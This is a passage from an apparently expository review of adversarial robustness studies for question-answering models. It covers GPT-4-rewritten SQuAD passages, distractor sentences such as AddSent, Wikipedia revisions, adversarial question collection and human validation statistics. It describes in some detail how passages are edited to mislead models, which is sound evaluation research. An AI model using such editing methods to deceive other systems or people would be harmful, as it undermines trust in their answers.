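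Levy and colleagues did not restrict the test to questions that each model had answered correctly, so these figures can only give a minimum success rate. GPT-4's inclusion match fell by 19.9 points from 95.6%, so it lost at least 21% (19.9 / 95.6) of the answers it had originally got right. GPT-3.5 lost at least 49%. The 36.2% from 2020 lies between these two minimums, but it counts every attempt, while each of Levy and colleagues' passages is the result of a search through many versions.

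### Rewriting without a target

Levy and colleagues included a control group, which the 2020 experiment lacked. For the control, they asked GPT-4 to extend each passage by one or two sentences, regardless of the question, and to rephrase the answer sentence without adding or omitting information. The words of the gold answer had to stay the same. The instructions did not mention distractors or shared words, and they did not use GPT-3.5 to guide the choice of edits.

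GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.4% to 79.2% on passages rewritten without a target, and to 69.8% on the targeted ones. Rewriting alone therefore accounted for 8.2 of the 17.6 points lost on targeted passages, or nearly half.

This share may be too high. Levy and colleagues do not mention checking the control passages by hand. In the main experiment, they discarded about 18% of the edited items because the edit had damaged the answer. If the control edits damaged answers as often, that alone could explain the drop of about 10 points in inclusion match. The control edits were meant to be gentler, so they probably damaged fewer answers.

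The remaining 9.4 points may come from the targeted edits' use of known weaknesses, from the program's choice of the worst of several versions, or from both. Picking at random among the targeted edits would separate the two effects.

In another test, Levy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only part of the edit. Its inclusion match fell by 9.6 points with just a distractor, by 3.3 with just the changes to the answer sentence, and by 23.3 with the full edit. They suggest that the two halves reinforce each other. With BERT, the effects of TASA's two halves had added up. The test with just a distractor used the short version of it, while 70% of the passages in the final dataset had a longer one, so some of the extra loss may come from the added length.

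Levy and colleagues also don't make clear how often GPT-4 took its wrong answer from the distractor. Their figure of 16.7% could be a share of all passages, which would be more than two thirds of GPT-4's errors, or a share of the errors alone.

They repeated the experiment using the June 2023 version of GPT-4, instead of the March version, to both edit the passages and answer the questions. Its F1 fell from 74.6% to 55.8%, about as much as before. They concluded that the problem was unlikely to shrink as models improved and might grow. Two versions of one model, released three months apart, are limited evidence for that, and later models would need to be tested directly. The second dataset also kept the 5.5% of items in which the edit had damaged the answer.

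### Revisions by Wikipedia's editors

The control edits were meant to be harmless, but GPT-4 made them on request. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Yulong Wu, Viktor Schlegel and Riza Batista-Navarro used edits that people had made to Wikipedia for their own reasons.

The edited passages come from the revision histories of every article in SQuAD's development set. Each revision was compared with the one before, and where an editor had changed a paragraph that SQuAD used as a passage, the new version replaced the original. Questions were kept if their gold answers still appeared somewhere in the new text. This check only searched for the answer string, so some of the new passages no longer support the answer.

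They then tested sixteen encoder models, all versions of BERT or close relatives that also mark a span instead of writing an answer. On SQuAD 1.1, none of the four versions of BERT lost even 1% of its F1.

One reason is that many revisions don't change the relevant part of the passage. In a passage about construction projects, an editor shortened the last sentence, moved it to the front, and reworded two of the other four sentences. The question was what construction projects can suffer from. The editor didn't change the sentence containing the answer, "preventable financial problems", and all sixteen models answered correctly.

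To see why some revisions led to wrong answers, the researchers took 384 questions from SQuAD 2.0 that at least one encoder answered correctly before the revision but not after it. They compared these with 384 that every encoder answered correctly both times. Among the answerable questions, the revision left the answer sentence unchanged in 34.5% of the cases that turned wrong and in 71.5% of those that stayed right.

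Because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases that turned wrong and cases that stayed right, these percentages don't give the chance that changing the answer sentence will cause an error, but they can be compared as odds. Editors had changed the answer sentence in 65.5% of the cases that turned wrong, which is odds of 65.5 to 34.5, or 1.90. For the cases that stayed right, the odds were 28.5 to 71.5, or 0.40. The odds were therefore 4.8 times as high for the cases that turned wrong. But about a third of the errors occurred with the answer sentence intact, so changes elsewhere in the passage matter too.

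The type of revision mattered much less. People sorted the changes into categories such as copy editing, new content and vandalism, and the mix was about the same whether or not the models failed. The amount of text changed was also almost unrelated to failure. Copy editing, which is supposed to improve an article, appeared in over 40% of the error cases, and some vandalism helped a model find the right answer.

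Unlike GPT-4 and the participants in 2020, Wikipedia's editors had neither a question nor a model's reactions to guide them. This probably explains much of why their edits caused a loss of under 1%, while deliberate edits had much larger effects. Whether a rewording does harm depends on whether it changes the words needed to answer a particular question.

### A test set built from encoder failures

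The average losses were small, but *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* also describes a harder test. A program selected 234 questions about the revised SQuAD 1.1 passages that at least one encoder had answered correctly before the revision and incorrectly after it. On this set, the inclusion match of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, or from 218 correct answers to 201.

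GPT-4o was not used to choose the questions, so its drop in performance is some evidence that a revision that misleads encoders can also mislead a very different kind of model. The drop does not show how often revisions mislead GPT-4o in general.

Suppose revising the passages turns 30 of a model's 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The model's score falls by half a percentage point. If the test keeps only the 30 questions the model now gets wrong, and leaves out the 25 it now gets right, its score on that test falls from 100% with the original passages to zero with the revised ones. A second model will also do worse on those 30 questions if it shares some of the first model's weaknesses, or if some of the revised passages no longer contain the answer.

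For each pair of revisions, the program also selected which version to treat as the original and which as the edit, using the order that caused more encoder failures. Some of the "edited" passages may therefore be older than the ones they replaced.

Damaged answers could explain all of GPT-4o's drop. In a related sample, human reviewers rejected 14% of the revised passages, about twice the size of that drop.

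The unselected revisions had little effect on most of the large models the three researchers tried. On SQuAD 1.1, the inclusion match of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell by 0.4%, and that of a version of Mistral rose by 0.4%. The researchers don't report GPT-4o's score on this larger set.

Models lost more on harder questions. On the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected to defeat BERT, thirteen language models lost an average of 12.7% of their original scores after similar revisions. On DROP, a dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, they lost 22.2%. Because these losses are relative, a small drop in points looks large when the original score was low. Searching the revised passage for the gold answer is also a weak safeguard on DROP. If the gold answer is "3", the passage may still contain a 3 even though the correct count is now 4.

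*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' accuracy fell as revised passages became less similar in meaning to earlier versions, while people's accuracy did not consistently fall. Models may do better on older versions partly because those versions were in their training data. But the effect in this study was weaker on tasks that need deeper reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the large loss on DROP.

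### Training on the failures

Training on questions or passages that fooled a model usually helps with similar ones, but helping with new kinds is a harder test.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomized experiment in which crowdworkers wrote questions instead of editing passages. They randomly assigned the workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool a similar network called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from different groups.

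RoBERTa did better on adversarial tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected against RoBERTa, its exact match was 21.9% after the first kind of training and 12.8% after the second. BERT was tested on a more varied set of twelve other datasets, and it did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions. On SQuAD, one of the nine, it scored 56.4% after training on ordinary questions and 42.6% after training on those that had fooled it.

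The way people write questions to fool a model may explain this. Workers earned a bonus for each success, so they had a reason to avoid questions that BERT handled well. In one sample, 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit. Editing the passage while keeping the question fixed would avoid the same bias.

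In the 2025 Wikipedia study, the three researchers retrained six encoders after adding about 5,300 revised passages, with 22,000 questions, to SQuAD 1.1's training data. The table gives F1 on the 234 selected questions for three of those encoders.

| Model | Before retraining: original → revised passage | After retraining: original → revised passage |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) | 70.5% → 47.6% | 63.4% → 51.9% |
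| BERT, larger version | 83.7% → 70.2% | 80.1% → 67.5% |
| DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) | 92.5% → 78.5% | 91.8% → 81.5% |

DistilBERT and DeBERTa improved on the revised passages, but BERT got worse. BERT still became slightly more robust by the measure in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, because its relative loss shrank from 16.1% to 15.8%. The loss shrank only because BERT's score on the original passages fell even more. On a similar set from SQuAD 2.0, BERT's score on the revised passages rose from 55.0% to 59.5%.

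Even the gains may be partly luck, because the original copies of these models tended to get the selected questions wrong after the revision. In the study by Bartolo and colleagues, copies of BERT retrained on the same data correctly answered about a fifth of such questions.

In one case, retraining did help with a new kind of edit. The same researchers trained encoders on passages with artificial changes to characters and words, then tested them on the Wikipedia revisions. The encoders often did better on the revisions after this training, and sometimes improved more than they did after training on real revisions. The weakest model improved most, and the larger ones improved less.

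In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained a version of ELECTRA about the size of the smaller BERT on a mixture of 80% ordinary SQuAD questions and 20% AddSent items. Its exact match rose from 68.9% to 88.4% on AddSent and from 85.5% to 90.0% on SQuAD.

They narrowed the gap further by training the model to prefer the right name over others of the same type in the passage. If S is the score of the gold answer and S₁, S₂ and so on are the scores of the other names, the training reduces

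−log( e^S / (e^S + e^S₁ + e^S₂ + …) ).

In the Corran bridge example, "Anna Reid" scored 6.5 after the edit and "Tom Hale" scored 7.2. The fraction in brackets is 0.33, so the penalty is 1.10. If training raised Anna Reid's score to 9.2, the fraction would be 0.88 and the penalty 0.13. With this addition, the model scored 90.7% on SQuAD and 89.9% on AddSent, a gap of 0.84 points.

These figures may be unreliable because the model may have trained on some of the test questions. The training mixture contained 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the number in SQuAD's development set, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also tested on that set. AddSent's items come from it too, some of them in several versions that differ only in the wording of the added sentence. The paper doesn't explain how training and test items were kept apart. If they overlapped, the model could have remembered answers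 instead of learning to ignore distractors.

Even with a clean split, the result would apply only to AddSent. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh leave tests on other adversarial datasets to future work. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF in 2017, it lost most of its gain after they changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence. None of these training studies tested the retrained models on passages that people had rewritten to fool them.

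### More text around the same answer

Adding text unrelated to the question does little harm. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. For each of 200 SQuAD questions, they kept up to 256 tokens around the gold answer, then added pieces of unrelated passages before this excerpt until the text reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They left out any piece that contained the gold answer.

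GPT-4.1's exact match score fell from 63.5% at the shortest length to 57.0% at the longest, a net loss of 13 questions. GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 54.5% to 52.0%, a net loss of five. With 200 questions, the margin of error on each score is about seven points either way, so both models were fairly stable. A distractor sentence evidently lowers scores much more by resembling the question than by making the passage longer.

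Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. *perturber* (2026) describes twelve cases where a doubled space, a typo or a similar slip in the question turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and the edits are to questions instead of passages.

Dhara and Sheth found a much larger effect on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. GPT-4.1's exact match fell from 57.5% to 30.5% as they added unrelated text. Splitting an answer sentence can turn a question that one sentence answers into one that requires two, so a split answer might also be harder to use in a long text. One could check this by splitting the answer sentences for the same 200 SQuAD questions and rerunning the test, preferably on newer models as well.

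## Whether human readers still find the answer

If splitting the answer sentence also confuses people, we can learn little about BERT from its failure on the edited passage. Rahurkar and colleagues had one human expert examine all the edited passages, and they report that the edits preserved the meaning and the gold answer. But they give no scores for people who read the edited passages without having seen the originals, so their experiment doesn't measure whether people do better than BERT.

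Measuring whether people still find the answer would require fresh readers for both the original and edited passages, because people miss some gold answers even in unedited text. On SQuAD's test set, a single person's exact-match score was 82.3%. A reader who saw two versions of a passage would remember the answer, so each reader could see only one version of each of the ten passages and answer at most ten questions. Three readings of each of 118 successful passages, the likely maximum, would take 354 answers and at least 36 readers.

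### What other studies measured

Other researchers did test people on altered items, or asked them whether the answer remained. In *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had crowdworkers paraphrase statements in Wikipedia passages, then compared how well people and models did on the edited passages. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people change words in film reviews to fool a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Other people then rated the edited reviews.

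| Study | Who answered or judged | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahurkar and colleagues | One expert | All the edited passages | Answer reportedly preserved, no figures |
| Jia and Liang | Three crowdworkers per item | Passages with an added sentence | F1 92.6% on originals, 79.5% under AddSent, 89.2% under AddOneSent |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Three non-experts per question | Questions written to defeat BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa | At least one gave the writer's answer for 87.95%, 85.41% and 82.63% |
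| Cao and colleagues | 63 non-experts in all | 150 passages edited by TASA | Answer preserved in 79.1% |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Five crowdworkers per question | Passages before and after a paraphrase | Right on both: people 93.65%, best fine-tuned model 72.80%, larger BERT 44.21% |
| *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* | Two people, and a third when they disagreed | 210 Wikipedia revisions that made an encoder fail | 86% still answerable |
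| Levy and colleagues | A manual check | 600 passages edited by GPT-4 | 18.3% discarded as damaged |
| Mozes and colleagues | Three or four raters per review | Reviews that people edited and that fooled the model | Sentiment preserved in 58% |

These percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting an answer as found. Bartolo and colleagues called a question answerable if at least one of three readers gave the same answer as the person who wrote it. Suppose each reader has only a 47% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

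1 − 0.53³ ≈ 0.85,

which is about the rate they report for questions written against BERT. In reality some questions are easy for everyone and others for no one, so the three readers' results are not independent. Still, 85% answerable does not mean that a typical reader gets 85% right. When Bartolo and colleagues picked one reader at random for each question in their test set, exact match was 63.9% and F1 76.9%.

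### Careless mistakes and real distraction

Jia and Liang come closest to the comparison that the 2020 experiment lacks, since they tested people on both the original and the altered passages. Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying the answer out of the passage. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed.

Human F1 fell by 13.1 points under AddSent, but most of that drop probably has nothing to do with the added sentences. AddSent tries up to five versions of a passage and keeps the one with the worst answer. Suppose a group of three people makes a careless mistake on 3% of items, whatever the text says. The chance that at least one of five groups makes such a mistake is

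1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14.

Choosing the worst of five would turn a 3% error rate into 14% even if all five groups had read the same unedited passage.

The wrong answers support this explanation. When people were right on the original passage and wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time. If every error lowered F1 by the same amount, distraction would account for about 0.273 × 13.1 = 3.6 points of the drop. AddOneSent adds one randomly chosen sentence, so it doesn't give people extra chances to make a careless mistake. It lowered human F1 by 3.4 points.

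The sixteen systems lost an average of about 29 points under AddOneSent, so the gap between people and programs is large and well measured for distractor sentences. These systems were older than BERT, however, and only 19 of the 118 counted successes in 2020 came from distractor sentences.

### Statements that people paraphrased

Nobody has measured the same gap for the other 99, but Ravichander and colleagues provide some evidence about rewording. They chose passages containing a negation, such as the word "no", the phrase "in the absence of", or a word with a negative prefix like "illegal". Crowdworkers rewrote the negated statement in three ways. One version kept the meaning (for example, "not homogeneous" became "heterogeneous"), one changed what the negation applied to, and one removed the negation.

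The same workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implied and answered them for all four versions of the passage. Nearly all the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". The workers had no model to fool, and they made their edits before they wrote the questions.

The researchers measured paraphrase consistency, which is how often a person or model answered a question correctly from both the original and the paraphrased passage. People scored 93.65%. The best fine-tuned model, a version of UnifiedQA that its developers had already trained on 20 question-answering datasets, scored 72.80%.

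Most of the model's shortfall comes from questions it could not answer in the first place. Its accuracy over all versions was 73.26%. If its results on the original and the paraphrase were independent, it would get both right only about 0.73² = 53% of the time. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions, but they are so close that the paraphrases can't have made the model miss many questions it would otherwise have got right.

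BERT's 44.21% is even less informative about rewording, because BERT had evidently not learned to answer these questions at all. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 51.50%, since a paraphrase doesn't change the answer.

People can therefore paraphrase an important statement and leave the answer clear to other people. They may not do so when they are watching for a model to fail, because an edit that destroys the answer also makes the model fail.

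### Why failures include more damaged passages

Suppose people make 1,000 edits, of which 950 preserve the answer. A model fails on 10% of those 950 and on 90% of the 50 that destroy the answer.

| Edits (all numbers invented) | Number | Model fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer preserved | 950 | 95 |
| Answer destroyed | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Although 95% of all the edits preserve the answer, only 95 of the 140 edits that fooled the model do (68%). Correcting a success rate for damaged passages therefore requires the share of successful edits that preserve the answer, which may be much lower than the share among all the edits.

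*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* reports that human checkers found the correct answer still present in 86% of 210 revisions, all of which had made at least one encoder fail. An encoder failed if its answer shared no words with the gold answer or if it rejected an answerable question, so boundary errors did not count. Two people checked the revisions, and a third settled their disagreements. With a sample this size, the margin of error is about five points.

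The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77. Kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both people independently marked 86% of the items as valid, they would agree by chance on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of them. A kappa of 0.77 then means they actually agreed on about 94%, leaving around 12 disputed items out of 210. The 86% therefore doesn't depend much on which people did the checking. The expert in 2020 worked alone, so there is no agreement figure for that check.

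The 18.3% of passages that Levy and colleagues discarded probably also reflects selection for failures, which favors damaged passages. The figure covers their SQuAD passages and 300 from NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They discarded 57 of those 300. Their program kept the edits that misled GPT-3.5 most, which would often include edits that removed the answer, so damaged passages may have been less common among GPT-4's edits before selection. Levy and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what counts as damage is partly subjective.

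Cao and colleagues had the people who judged TASA's passages also judge passages edited by two other programs. One of these, T3, only adds text without changing the original passage, yet people judged that the answer had survived in just 85.9% of its passages. In some of the other 14%, the added text may have contradicted the answer. In others, the judges may have been mistaken, but the samples included no unedited passages to show how often that happened. TASA's score of 79.1% is only about seven points lower than T3's, and each score has a margin of error of three to five points.

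### People who edit to fool a model

The participants' task in the film-review study was the closest to that of the 2020 experiment. Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 crowdworkers and gave each four reviews. After every change, the screen showed the model's new prediction, and colours marked the words that influenced it most. Participants had to make at least 15 changes to a review before moving on. They could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar.

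The model, a version of RoBERTa, was right on 93.8% of ordinary reviews. Participants fooled it on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. In a practice round without that requirement, they succeeded 86% of the time.

A separate group then rated each edited review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). An average below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive. By this measure, only 58% of the reviews that fooled the model kept their original sentiment. In many of the other 42%, the model's changed prediction may have been correct. If someone replaces "boring" with "relaxing" in a negative review, both the model and a human reader may rate the edited review as more positive.

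Among the reviews that did not fool the model, 90% kept their sentiment. These real data show the same pattern as the invented example above. They also suggest that ordinary disagreement between raters explains at most a small part of the 42%.

The 2020 successes were not necessarily damaged at the same 42% rate. The words that most influence a sentiment model are often the ones that carry the sentiment, so participants who followed the coloured highlights were drawn to the riskiest changes. In reading comprehension, however, an editor can leave the stated fact alone and rearrange the sentences around it. The 2020 participants could also rewrite a whole sentence when a single replacement word would have changed its meaning.

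These rates carry over poorly from one task to another. In the film-review study, 93% of the successful edits by TextFooler, the program that swaps in synonyms, preserved the review's sentiment. When Cao and colleagues used TextFooler on SQuAD passages, people judged that the answer remained in only 79.9%. The two studies used different judges and questions, so the difference doesn't prove that passages are easier to damage than reviews.

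Instructions to preserve the meaning are not enough, and this does carry over to the participants in 2020. Mozes and colleagues gave such instructions, and their participants often failed to follow them without necessarily noticing. The 2020 participants had similar instructions and only four minutes per passage, so the quality of the one expert check afterwards is very important.

### A zero that the selection guarantees

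Suppose fresh readers had answered 86% of the successful 2020 passages correctly. Comparing that with BERT's score of zero would be misleading, because the passages were chosen because BERT got them wrong, and any system would score zero on a set chosen that way.

In the test sets built by Bartolo and colleagues, people have an exact match of 63.9% on the questions written to defeat BERT. The copy of BERT that workers tried to fool scores zero, but retrained copies averaged 18.9%, so a different random start is enough to shrink the gap between people and BERT from 64 points to 45.

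One model can fail questions that another answers nearly as well as people do. On the questions written to defeat BiDAF, exact match was zero for BiDAF, 58.2% for RoBERTa and 62.6% for people. BiDAF's score alone therefore doesn't show that these questions require an ability that programs lack.

There are two ways to avoid the problem in the 2020 experiment, and both would give BERT some chance of being right. One is to score BERT and people on every attempt, including those that did not fool BERT. BERT's accuracy on that set is already known to be about 64%, since 36.2% of attempts fooled it. The other is to keep only the passages that fooled BERT but test retrained copies of BERT on them.

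### A human score that the selection raises

The way questions are selected can also favour the human readers. Before testing anyone, Ravichander and colleagues had five crowdworkers answer each question in their development and test sets. They generally kept a question only if at least four agreed, except for some "don't know" questions, which they checked themselves. They discarded 1,430 questions, about 15% of those two sets.

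They then used the same five people's answers to estimate human accuracy, which they report as 91.94%. For most questions, they compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other four. A question scores 100% if all five people agree and 80% if only four do. Apart from the "don't know" questions, human accuracy on the remaining set therefore could not have fallen below 80%, however hard the original questions were.

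Bartolo and colleagues removed every question from their test and validation sets that none of the three readers had answered as the writer did. Human exact match on the questions written against BERT averages about 61.6% over the two sets, apparently after this removal. All three readers had missed the removed questions, so putting those back adds only zeros:

0.854 × 61.6% ≈ 52.6%.

The filter therefore raised the human score by about nine points. Some of the removed questions were surely faulty, but Bartolo and colleagues point out that the filter can also remove valid ones. A valid question that three people miss shows where people have trouble.

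Both filters have a good purpose, which is to avoid blaming a model for a question with no clear answer. But they also mean that the human score measures how well people do on items that people find clear. Researchers could instead have one group decide which passages are valid and use a second group to measure human accuracy on those that remain. The second group's score would have no guaranteed minimum, although it would still leave out the passages that the first group found confusing.

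### Counting only valid successes

In 2022, a contest on Dynabench, a website where people try to fool live models, used a score that removes the reward for damaging an item. Entrants wrote questions about passages, and the score was the validated model error rate:

validated model error rate = attempts that fool the model and pass a human check / all attempts.

If somebody makes 50 attempts, fools the model with 20, and human checkers accept 16 of those 20, the ordinary error rate is 40% and the validated rate is 32%.

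The difference can change which method looks best. Multiplying each method's success rate in the film-review study by the share of its successes that kept their sentiment gives an approximate validated rate. The result is approximate because the researchers left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3.

| Who or what edited the reviews | Fooled the model | Sentiment preserved among successes | Approximate validated rate |
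|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| BAE (uses BERT to suggest words) | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic (evolves a set of edits) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

People had a higher ordinary rate than both BAE and Genetic but a lower validated rate. However, their valid successes took far fewer queries to the model, averaging 10.9, compared with 293 for BAE and 515 for TextFooler.

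A validated rate for the 2020 experiment would need the share of its successes that fresh readers could still answer. Nobody has measured that, so the following correction is purely hypothetical. If the share were 86%, as for the Wikipedia revisions, the validated rate would be

36.2% × 0.86 ≈ 31%.

The rate would be about 21% if the expert was right about only 58% of the passages, as with the film reviews, and would stay at 36.2% if the expert was right about all of them.

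This calculation keeps the damaged attempts in the total. At 86%, about 5 of every 100 attempts would be damaged successes. Removing those from the total as well would leave 31 valid successes in 95 attempts, a slightly higher rate of about 33%, assuming none of the unsuccessful attempts were damaged.

The correction matters more for the hardest passages. Participants succeeded on passage 1 in only 10% of their attempts. If all fifteen people tried it, there must have been at least two successes. With exactly two, and a 58% chance that each was valid, the probability that at least one was valid is

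1 − 0.42² ≈ 0.82.

At 86% it would be 0.98. Both figures hold only if the two edits are independent, and they would be too high if one participant had made both using the same faulty idea.
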